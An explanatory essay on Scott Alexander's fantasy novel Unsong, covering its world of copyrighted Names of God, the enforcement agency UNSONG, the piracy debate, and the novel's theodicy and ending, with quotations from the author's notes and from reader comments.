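# UNSONG, the United Nations Subcommittee on Names of God in Scott Alexander's Novel

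## What is Unsong, and what are the Names of God in it?

Unsong is a comic fantasy novel by Scott Alexander, set in an alternative present where certain strings of Hebrew letters work miracles for whoever speaks them aloud. The characters call these strings Names of God. A handful of companies own most of them, and the United Nations Subcommittee on Names of God (UNSONG) goes after people who use them without permission.

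Alexander is a psychiatrist who became known for the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. His essays cover medicine, politics, philosophy and much else, and some open with a note on how confident he is in their claims. Many of his readers belong to the rationalist community, a loose circle around his blogs and the group blog LessWrong. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In a 2026 Harper's Magazine article quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Slate Star Codex*, the critic Sam Kriss calls Alexander "a titanic figure in this scene".

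Alexander announced the novel on 30 December 2015 in the Slate Star Codex post *Introducing Unsong*. The prologue was already free to read on a separate site. He promised the first chapter by Sunday 3 January, then a chapter every Sunday and an interlude on some Wednesdays. He kept this up for nearly a year and a half while working full time as a psychiatry resident, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found incredible, as he wrote in *Unsong of unsongs*. The last chapter came out on Sunday 14 May 2017, and readers in Austin, San Francisco, Boston, Tel Aviv and elsewhere held parties for it. A revised paperback followed in 2024.

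The serial has four books, twenty-two interludes and seventy-two chapters. Alexander explains in Unsong's *Tosefta*, a set of notes he added later, that he chose these numbers. They match divisions of the universe that an archangel teaches in the story: four worlds, twenty-two paths and the seventy-two letters of the greatest Name. The first letters of the chapters, read in order, spell that Name.

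### The broken sky

The novel's history matches real history, apart from some omens, until Christmas Eve 1968, when the crew of Apollo 8 read the opening of Genesis from lunar orbit to a television audience of a billion. In Unsong's *Prologue*, the broadcast breaks off in mid-sentence because the spacecraft has crashed into a crystal sphere that surrounds the world. The stars and planets are images on this sphere, and NASA later puts its radius at about 250,000 miles.

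In *Chapter 7* of Unsong, the narrator, Aaron Smith-Teller, explains that the sphere was part of the archangel Uriel's machine, which bound reality to mathematical laws. Uriel used it because the Devil cannot exist in a universe that strictly obeys mathematics. When the crash wrecked the machine, the Devil returned and the Names of God began to work.

More precisely, the Names began to work again. In Aaron's history in Unsong's *Interlude ד*, they worked in biblical times and then faded as Uriel shut off the divine light that powers them. The last to fade was the shortest, the four-letter name of God in the Hebrew Bible. Its only effect is to kill the speaker, and it was still killing men in the time of Jesus.

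Alexander takes his account of the divine light from Isaac Luria, a real sixteenth-century kabbalist. In *Interlude ו*, Aaron explains Luria's doctrine using an analogy to electrical transformers. God's light would destroy the world at full strength, so it passes through ten vessels, each of which weakens it a little, as a transformer steps down voltage. The first three vessels held, the next six shattered, and the tenth, the material world, cracked. Evil exists because people live in the cracked vessel, among the debris. Apollo 8 made the crack worse and let in more of the raw light.

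The first months afterwards are very bad, though the novel tells them as comedy. Tuesdays stop happening. In Unsong's *Interlude א*, Uriel calls President Nixon on a prop telephone with no line attached to apologise for the disruption, and gives every human the ability to play the piano as compensation. By the spring of 1969, in Unsong's *Interlude ז*, Uriel has reduced the laws of physics to a version he can keep running. Much technology has permanently stopped working, television works only in even-numbered hours, and the Russians report demons coming out of the ground. By 2017, when the main story takes place, the world is more stable. Cars still run on petrol and computers usually work, because Uriel is drawing on his own reserves to keep them going.

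In the novel, scripture has largely proved true. Angels exist, and a fallen one comes to dinner. The characters still argue about what the Bible is, and one of them points out that the text came from Uriel, an angel who means well but is far from omniscient.

It also makes kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition of looking for hidden meaning in the letters and numbers of scripture, a science with results. In Unsong's *Chapter 1*, Aaron gives its premise that God made everything in his own image, so the structure of one thing carries over to other things. Aaron applies this to whatever is in front of him. When the clock on his desk shows 459 seconds to his next break, he notes that the letters of the Hebrew for "city of refuge", read as numerals, also add up to 459, and that ancient Israel had six such cities while his working day has six breaks. His refrain is that "nothing is ever a coincidence".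 The search for Names is the applied branch of kabbalah. In his notes, Alexander treats all the kabbalah in the book as an analogy for computing.

### The people

Aaron is twenty-two and bitter, though he denies it. Stanford expelled him after he published a way to break one of the klipot, the ciphers that let a company use a Name in front of a customer without revealing it. He lives in a shared house in San Jose with Ana Thurmond and her cousin Erica.

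Ana is a graduate student whose field is theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows evil. She argues in Unsong's *Chapter 5* that if we really understood God's goodness, we could predict the stock market, because it would do whatever was best for it to do. When Aaron points out that the world is terrible, she replies that this is the problem to solve. She and Aaron can read each other's thoughts, a side effect of a marriage ritual they tried as an experiment. Erica runs the household, cooks for its Sunday dinners and edits a magazine for the Singers, a movement that wants Names shared freely.

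Other characters are far more powerful than these three. The Comet King, a kabbalist born of the heavens, organised humanity's response after the sky broke and helped to create UNSONG. Many people took him for the Messiah. Aaron believes he is dead and would like to succeed him, but in the last chapter the Comet King turns out to have spent fifteen years in Las Vegas as the Other King. Thamiel rules Hell. Uriel, who keeps the physical world running, is more or less on humanity's side, but Aaron thinks he "does not entirely inspire confidence".

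### How people find a Name

Each Name has one particular effect. The Fertile Name speeds the growth of crops by nearly half, and the Purifying Name kills eighteen species of harmful bacteria. Most are much less impressive. In Unsong's *Chapter 6*, Aaron mentions Names that change the colour of flowers or make sugar taste bitter, and he finds a fourteen-letter one that points to the Moon. Longer Names are generally stronger and harder to find. The longest on record before the story begins, the Wrathful Name, has fifty letters and levels cities. An old kabbalistic book predicts one of seventy-two letters, the Shem haMephorash or Explicit Name, which would make its speaker nearly omnipotent.

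A person has to say a Name out loud, since thinking it has no effect. Whoever says an undiscovered Name feels a surge of divine power, which is how people know they have found one. The first discoverers found Names through Torah study, through prayer and meditation, or because an angel told them. Industry then found a method that required no holiness. Companies pay people the minimum wage to sit in cubicles and chant whatever appears on a computer screen until one of them feels the surge. Aaron has this job at a company called Countenance. In six months he has chanted about half a million candidates, at five seconds each, without success.

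Names are hard to find because there are so many candidates. Hebrew has twenty-two letters, so there are 22^36, or about 2 × 10^48, possible strings of thirty-six letters, a length that Aaron thinks "a little on the long side". He estimates that thousands of workers would need millions of years to get through them, which is far too low. Ten thousand people chanting day and night, at five seconds a string, would cover 2,000 strings a second, or about 63 billion a year. They would need about 3 × 10^37 years to finish, while the universe is only around 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

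The same workforce could get through every eight-letter string in about ten months. Each further letter multiplies the time by twenty-two, so ten letters would take about 420 years and thirteen would take four and a half million. Aaron's "millions of years" is right for strings of thirteen letters but about thirty powers of ten too low for the ones he is chanting. Hiring more people barely helps, because even ten times the staff could not cover strings one letter longer in the same time.

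Ruling out unlikely candidates makes the search easier. Aaron reasons that God would not have a stupid name, such as GLBLGLGLBLBLGLFLFLBG. Kabbalists have worked out more than a dozen numerological rules that all Names obey, and they use these to discard nearly every string before anyone has to chant it. Aaron's computer gives him only the strings that remain.

Figures in Unsong's *Chapter 4* allow an estimate of how much the rules narrow the search for Names. A factory of a hundred people, each testing a candidate every twenty seconds for eight hours a day, finds a new Name of ten letters or more about once a month, or roughly once in three million attempts. (Chapter 1 gives five seconds per candidate instead of twenty. Five fits Aaron better, since half a million candidates at twenty seconds each would take 2,800 hours, far more than six months of full-time work. At five seconds, the odds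 fall to one in thirteen million.) If the factory drew its thirty-six-letter candidates at random and still succeeded once in three million attempts, there would have to be some 10^41 Names of that length alone, and nothing in the story suggests so many. Almost all of the achievement therefore lies in choosing the candidates, which is why Aaron, who chants on the factory floor, dreams of becoming one of the theorists who narrow the search.

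Computers have not replaced the chanters. Hobbyists wrote a program called Llull that speaks a thousand candidate Names a second through a loudspeaker, covering about as many in an hour as the factory does in a month, but it has never found a real one. The accepted explanation is that a computer lacks the divine spark, so a Name has no effect when a computer speaks it.

The plot begins when Aaron removes this obstacle by accident. At the end of a shift on 10 May 2017, he finishes the last of a set of fifty-two-letter candidates and wearily mutters "meh" six times, which produces a fifty-eight-letter Name that gives a soul to an object. He sets Llull running on his old laptop, speaks the Name over it, and has two new Names before morning. The plan is to use the profits to buy more computers, give them souls as well, and keep finding Names, up to the Shem haMephorash. In his notes, Alexander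 calls this a sort of parody of an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an intelligent machine repeatedly uses its intelligence to acquire resources and uses those resources to become more intelligent. Aaron's version stalls within hours, when the Name does nothing to the second computer.

### From workshops to corporations

Nobody owned the earliest Names. In the years after the sky broke, inventors in small workshops built gadgets around the Kinetic Name and used the Luminous Name to cast light in strange shapes. Controlling a Name precisely could take hundreds of lines of additional prayers, which the best kabbalists wrote and gave away on the first computer networks. This period resembled the early days of home computing.

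The theonomic corporations, companies that find, own and license Names, took over this scene during the 1980s. They gained more control in the early 1990s, when the President of the United States and the Comet King set up UNSONG. From then on every new Name was copyrighted, and the companies also owned the prayers that controlled it. Some of the independent kabbalists went to work for the corporations, and others grew old and angry. By 2017, according to Erica, seven companies hold 86 per cent of all known Names. They are Microprosopus, Gogmagog, Amalek, Countenance, Tetragrammaton, ELeshon and Serpens, the largest, which has assets of $174 billion. In Alexander's key to the novel, these stand for Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Yahoo, eBay and Apple.

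The cost of finding Names would push even a fairly decent company in the same direction, though Erica puts all this down to greed. Aaron earns about $70 a day. A hundred workers at that wage cost about $154,000 for a month of twenty-two working days, in which the factory finds one Name. Aaron says it may take five or six Names to get a useful one, so the wages for each useful Name would come to roughly $770,000 to $920,000, not counting the theorists' pay.

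A Name has to be audible to work, so anyone within earshot who can remember the syllables can copy it for free and keep it for life. Aaron has trained himself to memorize Names he overhears. He splits each one into groups of three letters and turns each group into a person doing something to an object, so that one stretch of the soul-giving Name becomes Kim Jong-un flying on a giant lantern. He says the real reason clever people study memory techniques is to remember Names.

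## What does UNSONG do, and how does the ownership of Names work?

Names are easy to copy, so a company that owns one needs somebody to stop people using it for free. UNSONG does this, even in minor cases. In Chapter 1 of Unsong, an hour before Aaron stumbles on the soul-giving Name (which the characters call the Vital Name), a man in a black uniform takes him into an empty office and tells him he is in trouble for speaking the Wakening Name aloud. Aaron was tired, the coffee machine was broken, and he had left his licensed copy at home. The officer fines him $70, a whole day's wages, and warns him that a second offence will cost more.

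Aaron has done the same thing a hundred times without trouble, as has half his office. The fine comes to seventy cents per use over those hundred uses, which is cheap for something that replaces coffee. He is most bothered that the talk made him miss his break.

### Two directors

The President and the Comet King started UNSONG by persuading the United Nations to fund it. Its seal shows an aleph, the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, on top of the UN globe, with the motto "I TEGO ARCANA DEI". In Chapter 14 of Unsong, Aaron translates this as "Begone, I hide the secrets of God". A reader pointed out in the comments that the motto is an anagram of "Et in Arcadia ego", the inscription on a tomb in two paintings by Nicolas Poussin. Another reader interpreted that line as Death saying it is present even in a happy countryside, and thought the line suited an agency that watches everyone.

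UNSONG's first director was an elderly Brazilian politician with a hands-off approach. He went after the biggest gangs and the most blatant offenders, in what he called "decapitation strikes". The policy was popular, since nobody wanted the Mafia dealing in Names, but it did little good. Most people who used Names without permission had nothing to do with the Mafia and shared them with each other online.

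He died around 2007, and Malia Ngo took over. She had joined only two years earlier and had run a famous sting against gangs selling medicinal Names in the Harmonious Jade Dragon Empire, the novel's name for China. Ngo went after everybody. In her first five years, the theonomic corporations' profits roughly quadrupled. Many people attributed this to lucrative new discoveries, but pirated Names also became a hundred times harder to find, and Aaron thinks that must have helped. By 2017, if anyone had moved against Ngo, half the industry's leaders would have been complaining to the President within an hour.

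Ngo could make it hard to learn a Name that few people knew, but Aaron's office suggests that she could do little about one that half a workplace had already memorised.

### What the companies own

Companies usually copyright even the apparently useless Names they find, in case they later prove useful, and these Names then remain unknown in UNSONG's archives. The agency has also released a few toy Names into the public domain, which Aaron played with as a boy.

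The characters use "copyright" and "patent" more or less interchangeably. Under real law, a copyright would stop people from copying a Name but would not affect someone who found it independently, while a patent would stop both but normally expire after twenty years. Owners in the novel seem to have a patent's protection against independent discovery and a copyright's longer term. When Llull finds a Name, Aaron first worries whether somebody already owns it, and when he lists the significance of the number on his ticket, he includes the seventy years that copyright lasts.

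Most customers buy a scroll on which somebody else wrote the letters of the Name while saying them aloud, so they never have to speak it themselves. Aaron keeps his in a gadget called a scroll wheel (a pun on the computer mouse), and he once uses it to set off the Thunderclap Name and break up a fight over dinner. A buyer could presumably read the letters off the scroll and never pay again, and the first chapter mentions no obstacle except the law. Other customers pay for permission to speak the Name themselves. A hospital, for example, needs someone with a licence for the Purifying Name.

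### Klipot and how to break them

An employee who spoke a Name aloud to cure a customer's cancer would reveal the Name to the customer, so he speaks a klipah, or cipher, instead. The industry borrowed the word from traditional kabbalah, where the klipot are husks that shut in the divine light. In Aaron's example, in Chapter 5 of Unsong, the cipher replaces every A with E and every B with Z. The employee says EZZE while holding ABBA in his mind, and the Name works. The customer hears only EZZE, which does nothing for a person who does not know what it stands for.

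But a listener who hears EZZE can tell that the original also has the same letter at both ends and a different one doubled in the middle. In the twenty-two-letter Hebrew alphabet, that leaves 22 × 21, or 462, possibilities, which one person could try aloud in under an hour. A longer Name is much safer. Ten different letters could stand for any of about 2.3 trillion strings, and trying them all at five seconds each would take about 370,000 years.

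A codebreaker uses the same numerological rules that companies use to find Names. He discards nearly all the candidates because they break the rules, then tests the few that remain by speaking them. If a company uses the same cipher for several Names, his job is easier, because a correct guess at the cipher has to turn every one of them into something that obeys the rules. Companies are in a permanent race with the people trying to steal their Names.

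Aaron joined the codebreakers as a student. His method broke NEHEMOTH, one of Gogmagog's main klipot, with about one per cent of the effort that earlier methods needed. He posted a paper on it to a Singer bulletin board against his adviser's advice. This broke no law. "They couldn't make math illegal," he reasons. Gogmagog put pressure on Stanford, which expelled him. A few months later, the university's Applied Kabbalah department had a new professorship funded by Gogmagog.

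One reader of the first chapter called the arrangement "Divine Rights Management", after digital rights management, the technology companies use to stop people copying films, music and books. Film studios scramble the films on DVDs, and every player contains a key that unscrambles them. Customers therefore have a key at home, and in 1999 programmers extracted one from player software and published a program that unlocked the discs. Someone who speaks a klipah keeps the key in his head, so attackers have to exploit the regularity of the Names instead. A real Aaron might also have been in more legal trouble, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids Americans to distribute tools that break copy protection. In 2000 a federal court used it to stop a hacker magazine from posting the DVD program.

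### How UNSONG listens

An UNSONG listener caught Aaron, and a different officer fined him. Listeners tattoo the Sentinel Name above their ears and the companies' Names on their foreheads. According to Chapter 6 of Unsong, this lets them hear those Names from a couple of miles away, and they investigate if they do not recognise the voice or if nobody should be using that Name. They have to know a Name to tattoo it, so they cannot hear Names they do not know.

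UNSONG also ignores some uses of Names that it could hear. Later in Unsong, Aaron says the Luminous Name, which somebody owns, to light a dark library. He thinks UNSONG is no more likely to listen for it than the police are to wait on street corners for litterers.

The law is stricter online, where a webmaster who fails to delete a Name is as guilty as the person who posted it. Aaron has heard rumours that men in black uniforms visit webmasters to ask for IP addresses, and that the people behind those addresses go to prison or disappear. He also knows of a site in the Harmonious Jade Dragon Empire that listed about a hundred Names. No search engine would show it, and when he last looked it was gone.

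On the night he gives his laptop a soul, Aaron relies on the listeners being unable to hear new Names. When Llull finds the Name that points to the Moon, Aaron checks that he doesn't recognise the letters, then says them aloud. The next Name gives him perfect eyesight. He and Ana could sell it for millions and retire to Malibu, but he has decided to become the next Comet King. In the morning, in Chapter 7 of Unsong, the Vital Name fails on the second computer, and Ana wonders whether Names have stopped working. To find out, they try the others they know, and Aaron says the Moon-Finding Name again.

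UNSONG comes to the house that day. In Unsong's *Chapter 12*, Erica hears gunshots and sees that it has gone dark outside because somebody has used the Tenebrous Name. She takes the backpack she keeps ready for this, jumps out of the window into a tree and gets away, as she had always imagined. Ana is out buying milk, and Aaron tries to fight the agents but loses.

Aaron guesses that the Moon-Finding Name was bait, which Ngo had researched to catch people using Llull. UNSONG's archives contain worthless Names that the public has never heard of. If the agency worked out which of these Llull was likely to find and had its listeners tattoo them, anyone who got the program working would give himself away by trying the first Name he found. Because Aaron did not know the Name himself, he had assumed that UNSONG did not know it either.

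### The cell and the way out

Aaron wakes gagged in a cell in Ione, California. He had always heard that UNSONG used ordinary federal prisons. Since nobody has ever revealed that this place exists, he reasons that either the agency is very good with the Amnestic Name or no prisoner has ever left. Guards take him to a conference room, where Ngo questions him herself. She is five feet tall, wears pearls and is very polite, yet everyone near her feels that something is horribly wrong. She has the gag removed but warns him that if he starts to speak a Name, he will be unconscious before the second syllable.

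Ngo then cites the Keller-Stern Act of 1988, which requires anyone who discovers a Name of potential military value to give it to the American government in return for fair payment. She says she has no interest in punishing people who have never heard of the Act, which is most people, but Aaron now knows about it. The Act is several years older than UNSONG. Because it is an American law, the head of a United Nations agency is collecting possible weapons for one member state.

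She asks whether Aaron knows any such Name. He says no, which is true because he has lost the working version of the Vital Name. She then asks how he learned the Name that finds the Moon. He cannot think of a safe answer, so he says a dream taught him to find Names with a computer, and she orders him to describe the dream.

The dream is a klipah, a code that hides a Name. The speaker must know the Name he is hiding and deeply understand how each piece of the code corresponds to a letter. He cannot make up the code on the spot to fit the Name. He must also decide beforehand which pieces stand for letters, so that nothing between them could stand for other letters.

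Aaron's system for memorising Names can also hide them from listeners, because he settled long ago what stands for each letter. A dog having sex with a tree gives dalet, samech and tav, the first three letters of the Vanishing Name, and Zeus making a river gives the next three. Ngo and her guards then hear about a vampire's skull, Kim Jong-un in a lantern and Moses reciting a poem about tacos, before Aaron says "Neptune" and disappears. He has hidden the Name from Ngo as Gogmagog hides Names from its customers. The Vanishing Name only exchanges one danger for another, but he has little choice.

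Alexander came to dislike this scene. In Slate Star Codex's *Editing Unsong* (2019), he wrote that he still thought the idea was "pretty cool", but that it required the brilliant and terrifying Ngo to sit quietly while a young man talked nonsense at her.

### Should the Names be free?

The Singers take their ideas from Raymond Stevens, a Unitarian minister who wrote *The Temple and the Marketplace*. Stevens argued that the commandments against coveting and against taking God's name in vain were really about the Names, and that God had issued them thousands of years before anybody could understand them. In his view, God wanted an economy, the Temple, in which everyone would share the wealth the Names create, but the modern world had chosen the Marketplace and would suffer for it. Aaron thinks Stevens was something of a crackpot, partly because Stevens also claimed to find economic data in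 the measurements of Solomon's Temple.

A reader recognised Stevens as Eric S. Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* argued for open-source software. The joke is that Stevens's marketplace is a closed system, whereas Raymond's bazaar is an open one.

The book appealed to kabbalists who had lost their livelihoods to the corporations, and to teenage Marxists and hippies. President Cheney cracked down on the Unitarian Church in the early 2000s, and nearly all the Unitarians who remained were followers of Stevens. They sing forbidden Names at their services, which Aaron calls part prayer, part civil disobedience and part military training.

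Erica sums up the cause in a speech of about two minutes. She says Ethiopian children starve because Amalek charges farmers $800 in advance to use the Fertile Name. She adds that the Purifying Name kills two species of bacteria that resist all but the most toxic antibiotics, but two-thirds of American hospitals have nobody licensed to use it because they cannot afford Gogmagog's fees. She blames the seven companies that own most of the Names. She argues that poverty was once unavoidable because food and medicine were scarce, but that helping people now takes only a word.

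These figures come from a campaigner, and they are inconsistent. When Ana gives the same speech later in Unsong, the Fertile Name belongs to Serpens, and the fortune of Serpens's chief executive is $600 million instead of $9 billion. But her listener, Simeon Azore, who has invested in half of the most successful theonomics, disputes none of the prices. He objects only that Countenance overtook Serpens as the largest company three months earlier.

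A reader of that chapter made the better objection that saying a word costs nothing, so a company that turns away a farmer with $20 loses $20. A competent monopolist would charge Ethiopians less than Americans, just as software companies charge poorer customers less. Another reader replied that this is hard because customers will pretend to be poor. Either way, Erica's figures are good evidence that the system keeps useful Names from people who need them, but weaker evidence that greed is the reason.

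The officer who fined Aaron gives the agency's reply. He says that speaking a Name yourself is dangerous and that it is unfair to the people who worked hard to discover it. The second point is odd to make to Aaron, who is one of those people. He earns about two cents for each word he chants, and Countenance will own any Name he finds. The officer's better argument is that sales of scrolls pay Aaron's salary. Without paying customers, few companies would hire thousands of people to chant. Ana accepts this but would rather have Names "a little bit slower" if everyone could use them. She points out that basic science managed for centuries without such profits.

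Simeon thinks the argument about curing diseases misses the point. He believes humanity needs as many Names as possible to use as weapons before Uriel's machine fails completely. He cites the Drug Lord, a single mind that controls everyone who takes peyote and whose Mexican army invaded the United States in 1986. But this example gives his argument little support, because the Americans already had some Names, years before UNSONG existed, and were still slowly losing. The invaders retreated after the Comet King ate some peyote and frightened the Drug Lord from inside its own mind.

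Making some Names public would be dangerous, because the Wrathful Name levels cities and anyone with a good memory could use it. A commenter on Chapter 4 of Unsong imagined someone reciting it for fun, just because it occurred to him that he had never liked the city. Ana partly concedes the danger, because she wants to free only the "nondestructive" Names. But she also wants to abolish UNSONG and spend its budget on fighting demons, and she does not say who would then decide which Names are destructive or keep those secret.

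That would be hard, since a harmless effect can have harmful uses. In Unsong, Erica learns a Name that makes her invisible and uses it to rehearse assassinating Ngo. The Vital Name only gives an object a soul, but when the rulers of Colorado consider using it on a nuclear targeting computer, one of them warns that the machine would become more powerful than any of them.

The novel also shows safety being used as a pretext. In *Chapter 8*, a group of well-connected magicians persuades the government that all other schools of ritual magic are unsafe. The group becomes the American Board of Ritual Magic, and nobody can practise legally without an eight-year apprenticeship under one of its members. Two researchers then show that calling on a demon whose name was drawn from a bag of Scrabble tiles brings as much rain as calling on a famous one. The Board has them locked up for practising without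 a licence.

UNSONG has some justification, because some Names can destroy a city. But the ownership system does little to separate the dangerous Names from the rest. A hospital may use the Purifying Name only if it can pay, and Aaron got a ticket for trying to stay awake at work. A separate law, the Keller-Stern Act, already covered Names of military value before UNSONG existed.

Alexander never really settled the argument in the serial. He admitted on Slate Star Codex that readers had liked the contest between the companies and the pirates but that it "got dropped midway through".

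## Why is the agency founded, and why is the novel named after it?

Explaining the title means giving away the novel's ending. UNSONG is the agency's acronym, but "unsong" is also a word for evil. Aaron coins the word in Chapter 5, during Ana's talk on the Book of Job at one of Erica's Sunday dinners.

Job is a righteous man in the Bible who loses his children, his wealth and his health, and demands to know why. God replies from a whirlwind by asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and whether Job can catch the sea monster Leviathan with a fish-hook. Ana calls the Book of Job "the greatest disappointment in the history of literature" because God never answers Job's question.

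The guests try to do better. Ally Hu, whose parents told her they were going on holiday when the family was fleeing the country, wonders whether God is protecting people from a terrible truth. Eli Foss tells a Talmud story about Rabbi Akiva, who had to sleep in the woods because no one in a town would take him in, and so escaped the bandits who raided it that night. Erica thinks this is stupid because God could just make a world without bandits.

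Zoe Farr, who grew up Catholic, offers the traditional view that evil is only the absence of good. Ana disagrees because some people work hard at cruelty, even when they lose something by it. She once saw a video of the President's summit with the Devil, where a band played the anthem of Hell, and she thought it was the opposite of music, while silence is only the absence of it. Aaron suggests the word "unsong," and everyone laughs except Ana, who agrees with him.

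In his notes to Unsong, Alexander argues that if God's plan is like music, then evil is worse than silence, and somebody must have created it deliberately. He compares the mystery of why a good God would do that to the mystery of why the good Comet King would found UNSONG. He calls this discussion "the core question of the book".

Alexander uses the word "unsong" loosely. In the first chapter Aaron's timer shows 4:33, the length of John Cage's silent composition, and Alexander's note calls this "literal unsong", although Ana distinguishes unsong from silence. He finds another meaning in the epilogue, where Aaron thinks of the villains he had feared as "revealed to be unsung heroes all along".

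### The Comet King's reasons

Alexander writes in the same notes that the founding of UNSONG was "later revealed to have been for the greater good". TV Tropes' *Unsong*, a fan-written catalogue of the novel's plot devices, similarly calls the agency a "Necessary Evil". Alexander does not explain in the notes what that good was. The Comet King doesn't mention it either when he confesses to Aaron in Unsong's *Chapter 72*, although he admits to much worse acts than founding the agency.

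He had once led an army to destroy Hell, but had failed because he was not one of the damned. He then decided to get into Hell by sinning, as other people do. But he would be sinning to rescue everyone there, and such a good motive would keep him out.

The Comet King's wife Robin, a follower of the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, got him out of this paradox by selling her soul to Thamiel. He faked his death, became the Other King and spent fifteen years slaughtering people, thinking only of getting her back. This was selfish enough to damn him. One reader found it a strange loophole, since he still meant to destroy Hell.

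Even mass murder did not seem to be enough, so in the last chapter the Comet King kills his four children. If they had defeated him, they would have brought peace and plenty to everyone, but he says that would have been the greatest disaster in history, because Hell would have continued. Aaron has often thought of a line of poetry condemning people who "make compromise with sin". He cannot decide whether the Comet King has made the greatest such compromise of all time or is the only person who never made one.

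### God's answer

In Chapter 71 of *Unsong*, Ana realises that her ship's captain is Metatron, the angel who speaks with God's voice, so she can put her question to God himself. She asks about evil, even though Erica had once argued that anybody with a single question for God should ask for the Explicit Name, because an explanation of evil would leave just as much evil in the world.

God says that he wants the greatest total goodness in the cosmos. After creating the best possible world, he created the second-best, because it still contained some beauty and happiness. He continued with the next-best worlds, stopping before those in which evil outweighs good. Ana's world has a great deal of evil but is good on balance, so he created it too.

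In an earlier interlude of Unsong, Ana had raised a puzzle about creation. God was already perfect, so creating anything less perfect seemed to make things worse for no reason. Chapter 71 addresses this by having the perfect world exist and stay perfect, with the other worlds existing in addition to it.

In a vision that God shows Ana, Job suggests that God could have created many perfect worlds and no flawed ones. God replies that two things that are exactly the same are one thing, a principle that philosophers call the identity of indiscernibles and associate with Leibniz. A second perfect world would therefore have to differ from the first in some way. God made a world of pure bliss with a giant aleph in the centre and another with a giant bet, the next letter of the Hebrew alphabet. After a million million of these, he needed more elaborate ways to tell worlds apart, and in some he let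 random syllables work miracles. According to Alexander's notes, the Names exist to give God more ways to make one universe different from another.

Job, who is covered in boils, says he would rather be one of the inhabitants of the perfect world, who sit on golden thrones. God points out that they have no bodies, emotions, desires or language, and asks in what sense such a being would be Job. If God uncreated the flawed world, those inhabitants would remain on their thrones and Job would be dead. God adds that "there is no objective cosmic unemployment rate," meaning that nobody can say how many universes have a Job, but Job does not find this very consoling.

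Ana doesn't accept the answer either. She says that a world with an eternal Hell cannot be good on balance, whatever else it contains. God agrees and concludes that Hell must not be eternal. Endless torment would eventually exceed any finite amount of good, but torment that ends might not. Ana asks how Hell will end. God tells her to come and see, and Leviathan eats the ship.

The wording of God's answer to Ana ends Hell. Metatron had taken the Explicit Name away from the Comet King on the grounds that no murderer could keep it in his head, but the first letters of the answer's seventy-two words spell the Name. Aaron shares Ana's memories through the marriage ritual, so the Comet King can read the answer in Aaron's mind. The Name Erica wanted and the explanation Ana wanted turn out to be the same thing. As the Comet King sits with his sword pointed at his chest, Aaron has a vision of him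 speaking the Name in Hell and the flames going out, and then the Comet King stabs himself.

Some readers took this theodicy for a new philosophical theory. Others recognised it from Alexander's earlier Slate Star Codex piece *Answer to Job*. One of them recalled in the comments on Chapter 71 of Unsong that Alexander had said a philosophy article anticipated it by a few years. Another reader traced the idea to the ancient Neoplatonists and recommended *The Great Chain of Being*, Arthur Lovejoy's history of the belief that a good God would create every possible kind of thing. Leibniz's theodicy is different because he thought God had created only the best possible world.

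### Does the comparison with God work?

The Comet King's excuse for UNSONG is the familiar one that he accepted a harm because he thought it would lead to a greater good. Erica's objection about the bandits does not apply to him, since he is not omnipotent and has to work with the world as it is.

God's defence is different from the Comet King's. God created Ana's world, along with the evils that came with it, because it was worth having for its own sake. It was not a means to anything, and the perfect world would be no worse without it. The Comet King's case would match only if he had founded every possible agency that did slightly more good than harm, with UNSONG near the bottom of the list.

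But God also excuses a harm as a means to an end, as the Comet King does. When Job asks why he had to suffer without knowing the reason, God says that Job's ignorance begins a chain of coincidences without which the world would never have become good.

UNSONG is part of the same chain. Dylan Alvarez, a terrorist, kills Malia Ngo, who runs the agency, with Erica's help. His play about murdering her calls the agency a "plutocratic tyranny". Alexander traced what follows in his 2019 post on Slate Star Codex. Ngo's blood gets on an accomplice's clothes, and Ana uses it to open the last sail of Metatron's ship, which lets her reach God and ask her question. Without UNSONG, Dylan would have had no reason to kill Ngo, and Hell might have gone on for ever.

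Nothing in this chain suggests that the Comet King planned it, so his reason remains unexplained. Through this chain, the agency helps save the world in a way that none of its supporters or enemies understands. In his notes, Alexander offers the chain as an excuse for all the contrived coincidences in his plot. He says that only versions of the book with a happy ending can exist, however complicated the route to it.

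The comparison therefore helps us state the problem more than solve it. The Comet King and God are both supposed to be good, and both have made something that looks bad, but we can infer little about the Comet King's reasons from God's.

### An objection from a reader

In a comment on Chapter 72 of Unsong, a reader called Gradus argued that even a temporary Hell is "a categorical evil". Gradus held that no amount of good elsewhere can compensate for Hell, and that a world that has ever contained it is not good. Gradus added that the dramatic ending does not wipe away the earlier suffering, and that it would be cheating for God to heal the victims or remove their memories.

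Another reader replied that if the world were not good on balance, God would never have created it. This only repeats God's verdict, which Gradus was disputing. Someone else wrote a speech in God's capital letters, asking whether the whale puns and the computer with a soul should never have existed, just to spare the wicked a finite punishment. A reader called david conceded more to Gradus, pointing out that adding up good and evil is already a choice of values, and that nothing in the story shows that God's values are right.

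I think Gradus's objection is hardest to answer when it concerns particular people. God can ask Job whether he would rather not exist, and Job says no. Somebody who has spent decades being tortured in Hell might say yes, and telling her about the saints and the whales would not help. The novel's best response is in Aaron's vision, where the damned limp out of their cages singing and flowers grow around them. If they go on to have long and happy lives, each of them may be glad to have existed. But God's stated rule requires only that the world's total be positive, which could be true even if some people never got anything worth having.

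### Rewriting the agency

Few reviewers treated UNSONG as the centre of the novel. Aaronson thought the opening promised a story about Aaron and Ana's "struggle for supernatural fair-use rights", but that their battle with the agency soon became "just one subplot among many". Fans at TV Tropes likewise wrote that UNSONG "fades into the background" after about the first quarter. A reviewer at Fantasy Literature described the broken sky as a chance for Thamiel to conquer the world and for the Comet King to defeat him.

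Alexander had similar doubts. In the 2019 Slate Star Codex post asking readers how to improve the book, he called the fight over copyright "a kind of pointless piece of world-building". He proposed giving UNSONG more to do by letting it take over the United States, with the President as a figurehead or no President at all. He thought it would make even more sense as a kind of world government. He was not sure how this would happen, but suggested an alliance of corporations might step in after the novel's civil war between Bush and Gore.

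Alexander was also unhappy with Malia Ngo, the director of UNSONG. In the serial she is the half-demon daughter of Thamiel and Robin, the wife of the agency's founder, which means she was three years old when she took over. Alexander had explained that demon children grow very fast, but he admitted that this "seems like cheating". He also disliked having added a rape to explain her birth, and felt that one of the book's central mysteries deserved a better solution. One alternative was to replace her with a council of chief executives, but then he would need somebody else for Dylan to assassinate.

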